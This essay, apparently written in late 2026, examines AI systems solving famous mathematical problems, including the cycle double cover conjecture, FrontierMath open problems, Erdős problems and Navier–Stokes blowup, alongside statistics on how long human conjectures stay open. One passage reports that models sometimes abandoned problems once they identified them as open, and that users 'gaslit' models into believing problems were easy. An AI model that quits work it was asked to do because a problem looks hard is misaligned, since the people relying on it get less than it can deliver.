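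Daniel Litt suggests that mathematicians miss short solutions to well-known problems because they settle on a wrong belief about the answer, or because the solution needs ideas from a field most of them don't know. If he is right, specialisation has kept mathematicians from finding some good results. He can think of only a few earlier cases in which a clever short argument settled a well-known problem, such as Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, but he suspects there will soon be many more.

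### The cycle double cover conjecture

The next famous case, from July 2026, is harder to explain in this way. It concerns graphs, which are networks of dots joined by lines. A cycle is a path along the lines that returns to its starting dot without repeating any other dot. A cycle double cover is a list of cycles that together use every line exactly twice. For example, the outlines of a cube's six faces form one, because each edge borders exactly two faces. George Szekeres and Paul Seymour independently conjectured that every graph has a cycle double cover unless it contains a bridge, a line whose removal would disconnect one part of the graph from another. Graphs with bridges have to be excluded because a bridge can't be part of any cycle.

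OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the conjecture, and the proof is short. Geelen (2026), in *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem*, sets it out as follows:

1. François Jaeger had already proved that in any graph without a bridge, one can label each line with three bits, not all zero, so that at every dot each of the three positions contains an even number of 1s.
2. The new step uses linear algebra to turn these labels into colours. Every line gets two colours, and each colour appears an even number of times at every dot.
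3. The lines of any one colour therefore break up into cycles. Since every line has two colours, it lies in exactly two cycles.

The theorem in the first step came from the same field as the problem. Jaeger also wrote a survey of the cycle double cover conjecture, one of several surveys and books that *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI* (2026) lists. So he knew both the problem and the main ingredient of its solution, but didn't find the step that connects them.

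*Prompt used for “A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture”*, the company's published instructions to the model, lists many kinds of approach to try, without favouring any. One, "flow formulations", covers labellings like Jaeger's, from which the proof starts. The instructions also tell the model to assume that a complete proof exists. Up to 64 agents could work at once. The main agent had to start them on very different approaches, keep a register of the ideas they were using, and move some of them elsewhere if too many settled on the same one. Other agents had to look for flaws in every candidate proof. The model was told not to search the web to find out whether the conjecture was open, not to return with partial progress, and to spend at least eight hours "before even thinking of returning or giving up". It needed just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol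 Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American, in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, that most of the prompt was meant to make the model put in the effort. He suggested that something similar happens to people. Experts and students may spend less time on a problem that has a reputation for being hard, so it stays unsolved and its reputation grows.

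We can only guess whether the conjecture's reputation deterred human mathematicians, because nobody has counted the hours they spent on it. Alon said that it had received "a considerable amount of attention over the years", and people had proved many special cases. But reputation clearly affects models. When Epoch AI tried GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think on unsolved problems, the models sometimes identified a problem as open and stopped working on it. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who have solved several Erdős problems with AI, found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer. Barreto described their method as "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is".

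### Grading problems in advance

The difficulty of these problems would be easier to judge if someone had recorded their opinion of it beforehand. Epoch AI has tried to record such opinions with its benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems, which began with 14 problems and had 50 by the end of July 2026. Mathematicians propose problems they would like to see solved, and an editorial board of Bloom, Litt and Dan Romik reviews them. A computer program must be able to check each answer. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four grades of significance, and its pilot announcement, *FrontierMath*, gives an example of each.

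| Grade | What a solution would mean | Example from the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | At least two teams have worked on the problem, and it is at least ten years old, but no large research programme depends on it | A graph that proves a lower bound on a Ramsey number |
| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy if this were their typical output | A family of surfaces with any number of singular points |
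| Major advance | The typical number theorist or graph theorist would take note | A polynomial whose symmetries form the group M23 |
| Breakthrough | The typical mathematician in any field would want to know | A method for deciding whether a knot has unknotting number one |

These grades measure importance. For the pilot, Epoch AI also asked contributors how many mathematicians had seriously tried each problem, and the answers ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. To gauge difficulty, it asked how long the best-placed mathematician would need to work full time to have an even chance of solving the problem, and the answers ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. Most contributors stressed that these guesses might be no better than noise. Even specialists who are fairly confident about which problems matter can't say in advance how hard an unsolved problem is.

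The first problem to be solved was in the lowest grade. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Barreto and Price got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, and that models from three companies could then solve it at least some of the time. In August a team found a polynomial for M23, a problem graded as a major advance in the pilot. Epoch AI at first credited this solution to humans, because one member of the team said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and the AI reasoning. In September it introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI, and applied it to several solutions. It has also provisionally credited AI with a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions.

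By mid-September, the solved problems included at least one from the lowest grade and one from the second highest. The knot problem, the pilot's example of a breakthrough, is no longer on the list because Epoch AI decided its program could not recognise correct answers reliably enough.

Even grades fixed in advance sometimes change. According to its record of changes to the benchmark, Epoch AI removed a problem in March that had an AI-generated solution, because it decided that no solution would be worth publishing on its own. In July it removed a problem about hypergraphs that it judged "in hindsight" not notable enough. Both decisions may well have been right, but if problems lose their grade after AI solves them, the list will understate what AI can do.

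### Easy problems in disguise?

Scientific American suggested that AI companies keep finding "easy" problems that only look hard, for which a proof was always within reach. If this is the main explanation for AI's successes, the solutions should be short and use known methods. Many should be counterexamples, since people rarely look for those when they believe a conjecture. The supply of such problems should also eventually run low.

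Much of the evidence up to the summer of 2026 fits the view that the problems were only neglected. The unit distance and cycle double cover solutions were both short and relied on known tools. In July 2026 Epoch AI wrote that even the most impressive AI contributions to mathematics had consisted of applying known techniques. That month an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture is, roughly, that if a polynomial map's derivatives satisfy a simple condition, another polynomial map can undo it. Fortune (2026) reports that mathematicians verified the counterexample by the next morning. The counterexample was simple to check, but the conjecture was one of the best-known open problems in algebra, so it is hard to call it neglected.

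Neglect explains the results from autumn 2026 less well. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only 78 of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release were solved by a counterexample, and that 90 are on a list of the 500 most important open problems, as ranked by AI systems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, solved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. Number theorists had not neglected that problem, which had perhaps the most fearsome reputation in mathematics.

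In *About FrontierMath*, Romik expected at least one dramatic AI result within a year, but thought that for at least that long any breakthrough proofs would be fairly short and mostly produce counterexamples or rare objects. The Riemann hypothesis turned out to be true, so its proof is not a counterexample. It is less clear whether the proof is short, because its 17 million lines of Lean are a poor guide to the length of the argument. The original unit distance proof was 18 pages, but its Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the paper could cite, as Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains. Litt expected a burst of easy solutions over the coming months and years, followed by a lull. No lull had come by early December, but it is too soon to say that he was wrong.

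The bigger weakness of the explanation is that it can become circular. If we call a problem easy only because an AI solved it, then by definition AI can never solve a hard one. Tsimerman, who had tried the unit distance problem himself, warns that people are always tempted to call a finished proof "obvious after the fact". A short proof doesn't show that a problem was easy either, because it can still be hard to find, just as a six-digit lock combination can take a million attempts to guess.

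One way to test whether AI can solve hard problems, and not only neglected ones, is to choose the problems before anyone solves them. In August 2026 Bloom picked 65 of the most interesting and apparently difficult Erdős problems that were still open, containing 68 separate conjectures to prove or disprove. GPT-6 Astra solved two of these within a budget of $300 each, and five when Adamczewski and Bloom allowed it more money and more attempts. One of the five was Problem 1, a conjecture from 1931, which the model disproved. These five were therefore not obscure problems that AI companies picked because they looked easy.

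Repeated attempts also give some evidence of a problem's difficulty. Problem 74, which asks whether networks that are very nearly two-colourable can still need infinitely many colours, was easy for Astra, which solved it in all six attempts, once for only $47. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom believe that the six disproofs contain three distinct arguments. Astra solved two other problems, 548 and 571, in only one attempt out of three.

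How hard a problem is depends on who is trying to solve it. A team of AI agents resolved the cycle double cover conjecture in less than an hour, after graph theorists had failed to do so for half a century. Anyone who concludes that the problem was easy all along still has to explain what the agents had that the graph theorists lacked. Bloom attributes the AI's success on the unit distance problem to "superhuman levels of patience" and knowledge of a vast array of technical machinery. Both are advantages in research, even if they aren't what people usually mean by genius.

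## How often do human experts solve open problems, and what does their failure show?

The graph theorists who worked on the cycle double cover conjecture were not unusually slow. Many famous conjectures are still open when the people who posed them die. Nobody has recorded everything mathematicians tried and gave up on, so we don't know what share of their attempts failed. But a few people have measured how long well-known conjectures stay open.

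### How long conjectures stay open

In December 2010, Arbesman and Courtland estimated in New Scientist that there was roughly a 50% chance that someone would settle the "P versus NP" problem by 2024. The problem is whether a computer can quickly answer every question whose answers it can quickly check. They based their estimate on how long mathematicians had taken to solve 18 other problems. A reader objected that this leaves out every problem that is still open, which can bias the estimate.

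Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, used a larger sample that included open problems. For 144 conjectures from Wikipedia's list, they found the year each was stated and the year, if any, it was proved or disproved. By January 2012, mathematicians had settled 60 of them, and 84 were still open. In the simplest model that fits these data, every open conjecture has the same chance of being settled in any given year, about 1%.

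If h is this yearly chance, the share of conjectures still open is 1 − h after one year and (1 − h)^t after t years, which is very close to e^(−ht) when h is small. The share solved by year t is therefore about 1 − e^(−ht). With h = 0.01 and t = 50, e^(−ht) is about 0.61, so mathematicians would solve 39% of the conjectures within fifty years. They would solve half within 69 years (the half-life). The mean wait is longer, at 1/h or 100 years, because a few conjectures stay open for centuries and raise the average.

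In this model, a conjecture that has been open for 150 years is as likely to be solved next year as one posed yesterday. That can't be quite right, since people tend to solve the easier conjectures first, but it is a useful correction to the idea that an old problem must be nearly hopeless.

*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal) describes a similar exercise by the research group AI Impacts, which collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and checked in 2020 which of them mathematicians had since settled. The group used the Kaplan–Meier method, which is also used in medical trials where some patients are still alive at the end. For each age at which a conjecture was solved, the method takes the conjectures that had reached that age and calculates the fraction that stayed open. It then multiplies these fractions together. A conjecture still open after forty years counts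 up to age forty and then drops out, so nobody has to guess when it will be solved.

AI Impacts found a half-life of 117 years, which corresponds to a mean of about 169 years and a yearly chance of being solved of about 0.6%. Hisano and Sornette's figure of about a hundred years is a mean, so it should be compared with the 169 years.

| Years since somebody posed the conjecture | Share solved, Hisano and Sornette's rate | Share solved, AI Impacts' rate |
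|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 6% |
| 25 | 22% | 14% |
| 50 | 39% | 26% |
| 100 | 63% | 45% |

Both samples consist of conjectures famous enough to appear on Wikipedia. A conjecture settled within three years rarely has time to become famous, so the samples miss many quick solutions and overstate the typical wait. Hisano and Sornette saw signs of this gap in their data and dropped every wait shorter than twenty years to reduce its effect. People do seem to solve less famous problems faster. Before people began using AI, roughly a tenth of the open Erdős problems on Thomas Bloom's website were solved each year, counting rediscovered proofs.

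Other biases work in the opposite direction. Bergal suggests that people are more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, in which case the lists are missing old conjectures that nobody solved. The number of conjectures has also grown by about 2% a year, roughly as fast as the world's population. Most conjectures on the list are therefore young, and one from 1980 had been open for at most 32 years by 2012. Three other curves fitted the data about as well as the 1% model, and Hisano and Sornette conclude only that they can't reject that model.

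They still used it to revise the forecast for P versus NP, which remains unsolved, and got a 41% chance of a solution by 2024. This looks like a mistake. They write that they allowed for the growing number of mathematicians, but 41% is also what the simple formula gives for the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. By 2012, about 40 of those years had passed without a solution. At 1% a year, a problem still open in 2012 had only about an 11% chance of being solved in the next twelve years.

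### Hilbert's list and the Millennium Prize list

Wikipedia's editors chose their conjectures with hindsight, but two well-known lists were written before anyone had solved the problems on them. David Hilbert published 23 problems after a lecture in Paris in 1900. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, written about 114 years later, the philosopher David Chalmers counted about ten of them as clearly solved and seven as partially solved. At the two rates above, mathematicians would have solved 68% or 49% of the problems by then. His count gives 43% without the partial solutions and 74% with them, which is consistent with either rate.

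The time it took to solve Hilbert's problems varied widely. Max Dehn solved the third in 1900, the same year Hilbert presented his list, by showing that one cannot always cut up a solid with flat faces and reassemble the pieces into another of equal volume. The tenth asked for a procedure to decide whether an equation of a certain kind has whole-number solutions, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such procedure exists. Mathematicians have shown that the first, a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets, cannot be proved or disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics, but they still disagree about whether this counts as a solution. Two others are too vague for anyone to say what would settle them.

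In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven problems. Over the next quarter of a century people working without AI solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in papers of 2002 and 2003. At Hisano and Sornette's rate one would expect about 1.5 solutions in 25 years, and at AI Impacts' rate about 1.0. A single solution was therefore a normal result, even for the best-known prize problems in mathematics. (The institute's official tally will lag behind the AI results of 2026, because, as MathWorld explains, it considers a solution only after two years in print and general acceptance by mathematicians.)

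### Why experts get stuck

Mathematicians who can't prove a conjecture usually have all the information they need but lack an idea. Experts in other fields get stuck for different reasons, and a cleverer solver would not always help.

The main obstacle in quantum gravity is a lack of data. Physicists have looked for most of a century for a theory that combines quantum mechanics with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. They have candidates, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, but the effects that would most clearly distinguish them appear at energies about a million billion times higher than those in the largest particle collider. Each candidate also has unsolved mathematical problems, so better ideas would help too. But without a test, someone who had the right theory would find it hard to convince others.

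Alzheimer's researchers can run experiments, but the experiments are slow. Many researchers suspect that a build-up of the protein amyloid in the brain starts the disease, and drugs that remove amyloid slow patients' decline, though only modestly. The build-up begins many years before symptoms appear, researchers can't easily take samples from a living brain, and a large trial takes years. Someone with a correct hypothesis about the cause might therefore need a decade to confirm it.

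Chalmers argues that philosophers have converged on the truth about the big questions much less than mathematicians and natural scientists have, though he doesn't deny that philosophy makes progress. His evidence includes a 2009 survey of philosophers at 99 leading departments, about 47% of whom replied. On 23 of its 30 questions, the most popular view had less than 60% support. For example, 57% of respondents favoured physicalism, the view that everything about the mind is physical, and 27% rejected it. They were even more divided over "zombies", imagined beings physically identical to us but without consciousness. About 36% thought zombies conceivable but impossible, 23% thought them possible, and 16% thought we can't coherently conceive of them.

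Chalmers compares Hilbert's list with the questions in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of Russell's questions and have come close on almost none. He traces this to the methods available. A mathematical proof starts from axioms that everyone accepts, and an experiment starts from observations that others can repeat, but a philosophical argument nearly always contains a premise that opponents can reject without giving up much else. For example, someone may argue that consciousness isn't physical because zombies are possible, and a physicalist will deny that they are. Both sides then end up with more sophisticated versions of the views they started with.

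This doesn't explain why philosophers lack better premises, and Chalmers considers seven deeper explanations but finds none sufficient. One is that once people find a reliable way to settle a group of questions, those questions become a new science, as happened with physics and psychology, while the unsettled ones stay in philosophy. He accepts that this happens, but notes that psychology has not done much to settle how the mind relates to the body. Another is that the two sides of a debate use words differently and talk past each other. He thinks this is true of much of the debate about free will but quite implausible for consciousness.

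Another possibility is that people aren't intelligent enough. Peter van Inwagen argues that answering the big questions must require some level of intelligence, and that this level is probably above ours. We have made so little progress that we are unlikely to be far above it, he reasons, and it would be a strange coincidence if we were exactly at it. Chalmers replies that we seem to be just barely at the level that science and mathematics require, so the coincidence isn't so strange. He thinks nobody knows who is right. If van Inwagen is right, Chalmers adds, we might still get answers by enhancing our own intelligence or by building artificial beings more intelligent than we are.

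An AI system that found the true account of consciousness would, like a human philosopher, still have to persuade its opponents. Unless it also found premises that they couldn't comfortably reject, its answer would become another disputed position, which would look like a failure to outsiders.

### Is research getting harder?

The number of researchers has grown enormously, so one might expect a flood of discoveries. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, argue that each researcher now achieves much less. (This is the economist Nicholas Bloom, not the mathematician Thomas Bloom.) They begin with simple accounting:

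growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Engineers kept this up for nearly half a century, but by the time of the study each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity had therefore fallen by nearly 7% a year. It fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for deaths prevented from cancer and heart disease. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has slowed somewhat, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

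These figures depend on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that each one raises output by a fixed percentage. Going from a billion transistors to two billion therefore counts the same as going from a thousand to two thousand. If a team of constant size added the same number of transistors every year, its productivity on this measure would fall, although most people would say it was working as well as ever. The economists acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

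Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, count patents instead. Over 45 years of data on American firms, average patents per unit of research spending rose, while firms' growth, adjusted for patents, declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which discusses an earlier version of the study, puts the increase in patents per unit of research spending at 50% since 1977, though the data vary so much that one can be confident only that there was no large fall. Breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, tripled per dollar of research. Asterisk concludes that firms still invent as well as they used to, but that markets have become worse at rewarding the most innovative firms.

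Patent counts are also an imperfect measure, since a firm can split one invention into several patents or start patenting things it used to keep secret. Studies of "disruption" are less encouraging. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers that cite it tend not to cite the older work in its reference list, which suggests that it has replaced that work. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, the large majority of which found a decline. One, which analysed the text of US patents rather than citations, found that average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Three members of the team made the original claim of a decline in 2023, so they aren't neutral, but they include studies that contradict their claim.

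*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) makes the critics' case that faulty records explain the decline. If a database is missing a paper's reference list, it can't show later papers citing both the paper and its references, so the paper looks perfectly disruptive. Disruptiveness could therefore appear to decline because the records have improved. Wu and colleagues answer that the decline persists in the critics' own dataset and regression, and that it also appears in studies that don't use citations, including ones on cars, mobile phones and Japanese woodblock prints. This makes it hard to blame faulty records for the whole decline.

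Among 41 million papers, the share that count as disruptive fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. This may explain why both sides seem partly right. Science as a whole may be producing as many upheavals as before, even though any one paper is much less likely to cause one. Human scientists have never come close to making a major discovery in every paper, and they are further from it now than they were sixty years ago, so it is unreasonable to expect that of an AI system.

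### What a failure shows

Suppose we start with a 50% probability that a person or model can solve problems of a certain kind. Each failure should lower that probability, by an amount that depends on how often a solver with that ability would still fail.

Let s be an able solver's chance of success on each attempt, and assume that a solver who isn't able never succeeds. An able solver fails n times in a row with probability (1 − s)^n, and one who isn't able fails every time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the solver is able after n failures is

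(1 − s)^n / ((1 − s)^n + 1)

Even an able solver might succeed in only 2% of attempts at hard problems. The probability that it fails thirty times in a row is then 0.98^30, or about 0.55, so after thirty failures we should still think it 35% likely that the solver is able. On easier problems, where an able solver succeeds half the time, the probability that it fails five times in a row is only 0.03, and after five failures the probability that the solver is able falls to 3%. On the hard problems, it would take more than 170 failures to lower that probability to 3%.

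For a famous conjecture, s is far below 2%. Suppose a hundred able mathematicians work on one and together have a 1% chance of solving it in any year. Each then has about a 0.01% chance a year, or 0.4% over a forty-year career. If someone with a 50% probability of being able spends a whole career on the conjecture and fails, that probability falls to 49.9%.

The same arithmetic applies to AI models. About 2% of AI attempts on Erdős problems in early 2026 succeeded, roughly the rate assumed above, so thirty wrong answers would have given little reason to call a model incapable. But five failures in a row on school-level problems would be good evidence that a model or a person couldn't do such problems.

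The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and they often aren't. If a model makes thirty runs that all follow the same unworkable approach, the thirty failures provide little more evidence than one would. Human attempts can overlap in the same way, as they did among the geometers who looked only for a proof of the unit distance conjecture.

A success is usually much stronger evidence than a failure. Under the assumption above, a single solution proves that the solver is able. In practice, a solver that isn't able might occasionally get lucky or retrieve an existing answer. If that happens in one attempt in a thousand, a success on the 2% problems raises the probability that the solver is able from 50% to about 95%. If retrieval is as common as real solving, a success is no evidence of ability, so the literature searches that follow an AI solution matter a great deal.

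One person's failure to solve a problem is also poor evidence that nobody else can. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, twice spent considerable time on a problem that GPT-5.6 Pro then solved at its first attempt. Gowers is plainly able, so his failures must have been the ordinary kind that able people have all the time.

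### One mathematician and the whole profession

So far this supports the reply that human experts fail too. But, as Patel objected, some people do succeed. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is enough to show that people can solve major problems. Scott Alexander's statement that "humans also can't do this" is true of almost any individual, including nearly every mathematician, but mathematicians as a group have solved many famous conjectures.

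A group can succeed regularly even if its members almost never do. If a hundred people each have a one in a thousand chance, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is nearly 10%. Mathematicians do better than they would working independently because they use each other's work, and many who never solve a famous problem contribute something to its eventual solution. Perelman built his proof of the Poincaré conjecture on a method that Richard Hamilton had spent two decades developing, and he turned down the Clay Institute's million-dollar prize because it had not been offered to Hamilton as well. Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for more than three centuries, and Physics World notes that Wiles had to develop numerous new tools to prove it.

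Most mathematicians aren't trying to solve famous conjectures. Lauren Williams of Harvard told The Washington Post (2026) that it is a misconception that all they do is "pull a conjecture from a box and try to prove it". Counting everyone who hasn't proved the Riemann hypothesis as a failure would make human experts look much worse than they are. Similarly, the millions of people who used chatbots before 2025 without making a discovery were mostly asking for help with emails and homework, so their chats don't count as failed attempts at science.

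One run of a model is roughly like one person's attempt at a problem. The nearest counterpart to the mathematical profession is all AI systems together, including all their runs and any results they can share. In early 2025, AI systems as a whole had produced no major discovery. This was stronger evidence against AI than one mathematician's failure is against that mathematician, but how much stronger depended on how many serious attempts people had made with AI, which nobody had counted. Since the results of 2026, AI systems have had their own examples of major discoveries, so they no longer differ from the profession in this respect.

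### A limit on people and machines alike

Some questions may be out of reach for any solver. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram made this case in *Can AI Solve Science?* (March 2024), concluding that AI "inevitably and firmly" could not answer every scientific question that people have left open.

His reason is what he calls computational irreducibility. An example is a row of black and white cells, with a rule that sets each cell's colour in the next row from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules. Under some of them the pattern soon repeats, so we can work out the millionth row without computing all the rows before it. Under others, such as the one Wolfram calls rule 30, a single black cell grows into a pattern so irregular that nobody knows a general shortcut, and we have to compute the rows one after another.

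Wolfram thinks that much of nature is like rule 30. He treats everything that happens as a computation, including the weather and a physicist's thoughts, and proposes that almost all computations that aren't obviously simple are equally sophisticated. If so, neither a brain nor an AI system can systematically get ahead of what it is trying to predict, because its own computation is no more sophisticated. Even someone who knew all the laws of nature would have to wait to see what many systems did.

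In Wolfram's account, science is possible because every irreducible system contains "pockets of reducibility", aspects that we can predict with limited effort. For example, we can't follow every molecule in a gas, but we can relate the gas's pressure to its temperature. Wolfram expects AI to be useful for finding new pockets, and he expects that there will always be more to find.

The essay's separate claim about neural networks has held up less well. Wolfram trained a network with about 800,000 adjustable values on 32 million examples of cell patterns and tested whether it could continue new ones. It got the simple parts right, but the complicated parts only vaguely. He concluded that AI does "shallow computation" and fails when a question needs many exact steps. That is a fair description of his network, which had to predict the result in one step. But an agent that can write and run a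 program would compute the pattern row by row, as Wolfram does. He warned that later engineering advances might change his conclusions.

The general argument rests on a principle that Wolfram has not proved, although mathematicians have proved related results, such as Matiyasevich's theorem that no procedure can determine, for every Diophantine equation, whether it has integer solutions. Even if the principle is true, it applies equally to people and machines. If the only way to predict a system is to simulate it, a physicist and a language model both have to simulate it, and whichever has the faster computer has the advantage. The principle also only rules out solving every problem, which isn't necessary for solving a major one.

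We can't tell from experts' failure to solve a problem whether it has a shortcut. People usually learn that only when somebody finds one. At the start of November 2026, nobody could say with confidence whether the Riemann hypothesis had a proof that a person or a machine could find.

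## How much of an AI solution is owed to people?

People who solve famous problems usually have help, as Perelman had from Hamilton's work on the Poincaré conjecture. The AI systems that solved famous problems in 2026 also had help, so it is true in a weak sense that AI succeeds only with help. How much this matters depends on what the help was and whether a human solver would also have needed it. The Navier–Stokes problem is a good case because the people involved have published detailed but conflicting accounts of who did what.

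### The equations and the prize problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid such as water. Let u be the fluid's velocity at each place and time, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (how strongly it resists flowing, which is more for honey than for water) and f any outside force. For a fluid of constant density, the equations are

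∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f, with ∇ · u = 0

The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. It has two terms because a parcel can speed up either when the flow around it changes or when it drifts to a place where the flow is faster. The right side combines the effect of viscosity (which evens out differences in speed between neighbouring parcels), the push from high pressure towards low pressure, and the outside force, such as gravity or a propeller. The short equation at the end means that the fluid can't be compressed. Most of the difficulty comes from (u · ∇)u, which multiplies the velocity by its own rate of change, so fast motion can produce still faster motion. Setting the viscosity to zero gives the simpler Euler equations.

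A finite-time singularity, or "blowup", happens if a smooth flow reaches infinite speed at a definite moment. No real fluid can do this. Real fluids consist of molecules, so a singularity would mark the point where the Navier–Stokes equations stop describing them. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the equations always have solutions in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* quotes Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid, as saying that ten years ago nobody believed in a singularity for Navier–Stokes.

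Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official version of the problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000. It contains four statements, and a proof of any one of them would settle the problem. Under statements A and B, flows with no outside force always stay smooth, either in infinite space (A) or in a space that repeats in every direction (B). Under statements C and D, flows in these two spaces can break down, and a smooth outside force is allowed. The force has to be smooth because otherwise the force itself could push the fluid to infinite speed.

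A and C can therefore both be true, since a flow might break down only under an outside force. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof of C and D in which a fluid at rest develops a singularity under a smooth force while its total energy stays finite. Because the proof relies on that force, A may still be true.

Many specialists had wanted an answer without a force. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett quotes Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago, who said that OpenAI had settled the Clay problem but that "the main problem for the Navier-Stokes equations" was still open. Later in September, three other mathematicians proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without the force. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026) shows that an arbitrarily weak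 force is enough if the fluid is already moving in the right way, but it has to be a very particular force, unlike anything in nature.

Howlett calls this a loophole in the wording of the problem. That is a fair comment on how interesting the result is, but C had been in the official statement for 26 years, and anyone could have tried to prove it. Córdoba also defends the forced version, arguing that every fluid we know of is subject to some outside force.

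### How the proof works

Any flow satisfies the equations with the right outside force, which is whatever is left over after putting the flow's velocity and pressure into the equations. It is hard to find a flow whose speed becomes infinite while this force stays smooth, because several terms have to grow without limit and cancel almost perfectly.

OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, a paper of about 165 pages, describes a flow with a core, an exterior and a ring between them.

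The core is a spinning column. Fluid spins faster as it spirals in towards the axis, much as a skater does when pulling in her arms, and then escapes upwards and downwards. The column gets smaller and thinner as the singularity approaches. If τ is the time remaining, its radius is roughly proportional to τ^(1/2), its height to τ^(1/2 − h) and its highest speeds to τ^(−1/2 − h), where h is a fixed positive number below 1/100. When the time remaining falls by a factor of 10,000, the radius shrinks by a factor of 100 and the highest speeds rise by a factor of slightly more than 100.

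These powers also show why the energy stays finite even though the speed becomes infinite. The column's volume is proportional to radius² × height, or τ^(3/2 − h). Its kinetic energy is proportional to volume × speed², or τ^(1/2 − 3h), which shrinks to zero as τ does because the volume shrinks faster than speed² grows.

In the exterior, the fluid circles the axis more slowly the farther out it is, and it needs no outside force. The two flows don't fit together in the ring, and making them fit would take an outside force that grows without limit.

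OpenAI's solution fills the ring with small ripples called pulses. An extremely weak outside force starts each pulse, which then grows by taking energy from the difference in speed between neighbouring layers of fluid, until viscosity damps it. The velocities in a pulse average to zero around the ring, but their effects on the main flow don't, because fluid moving outward with extra spin and fluid moving inward with too little spin both produce a net outward transfer of spin. Two families of pulses, mixed in the right proportions, transport just enough momentum to make the core and the exterior fit together. Later pulses are smaller and shorter, and further corrections remove the remaining errors, so the leftover force is smooth right up to the singularity.

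### The earlier work

Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years studying singularities in fluids driven by an outside force, when hardly anyone else did. Since 2013 most specialists had used computers to simulate a flow that seemed to blow up, then tried to prove that the errors in the simulation were harmless. Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 dissertation used no computer. By 2023 they had produced singularities in a version of the Euler equations, but the force was too rough to meet the Clay Institute's conditions.

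They build a solution in layers. *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (Tao, 2026) explains how to add a layer. One starts with a smooth flow and the force that sustains it, and adds a much finer ripple that becomes important only shortly before the singularity. If the ripple is large but needs only a tiny extra force, one can repeat the step with finer and finer ripples. In the limit, the flow becomes singular while the force stays under control. Large ripples can need so little extra force because the existing flow amplifies them exponentially, as Tao (2026) noted in a shorter post.

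Like Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach, OpenAI's proof uses an outside force and lets a large flow amplify small ripples on finer and finer scales. But the ripples have a substantially different role. In Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach, they create the singularity and, in Tao's description, hardly affect the larger flow. In OpenAI's proof, the core becomes singular by itself, and the ripples, or pulses, are included for their effect on the larger flow. It seems fair to credit the two men with the proof's general strategy but not all of its techniques.

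Others think the debt is larger. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that they were the heroes of the story. The European Mathematical Society (2026) wrote that the solution "does not come out of a vacuum" and follows a strategy closely related to one suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, pointing to references 6 to 8 in OpenAI's paper. The historical introduction to the 8 September version discusses Leray, Tao and many others, but doesn't mention Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa.

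### OpenAI's 88 hours

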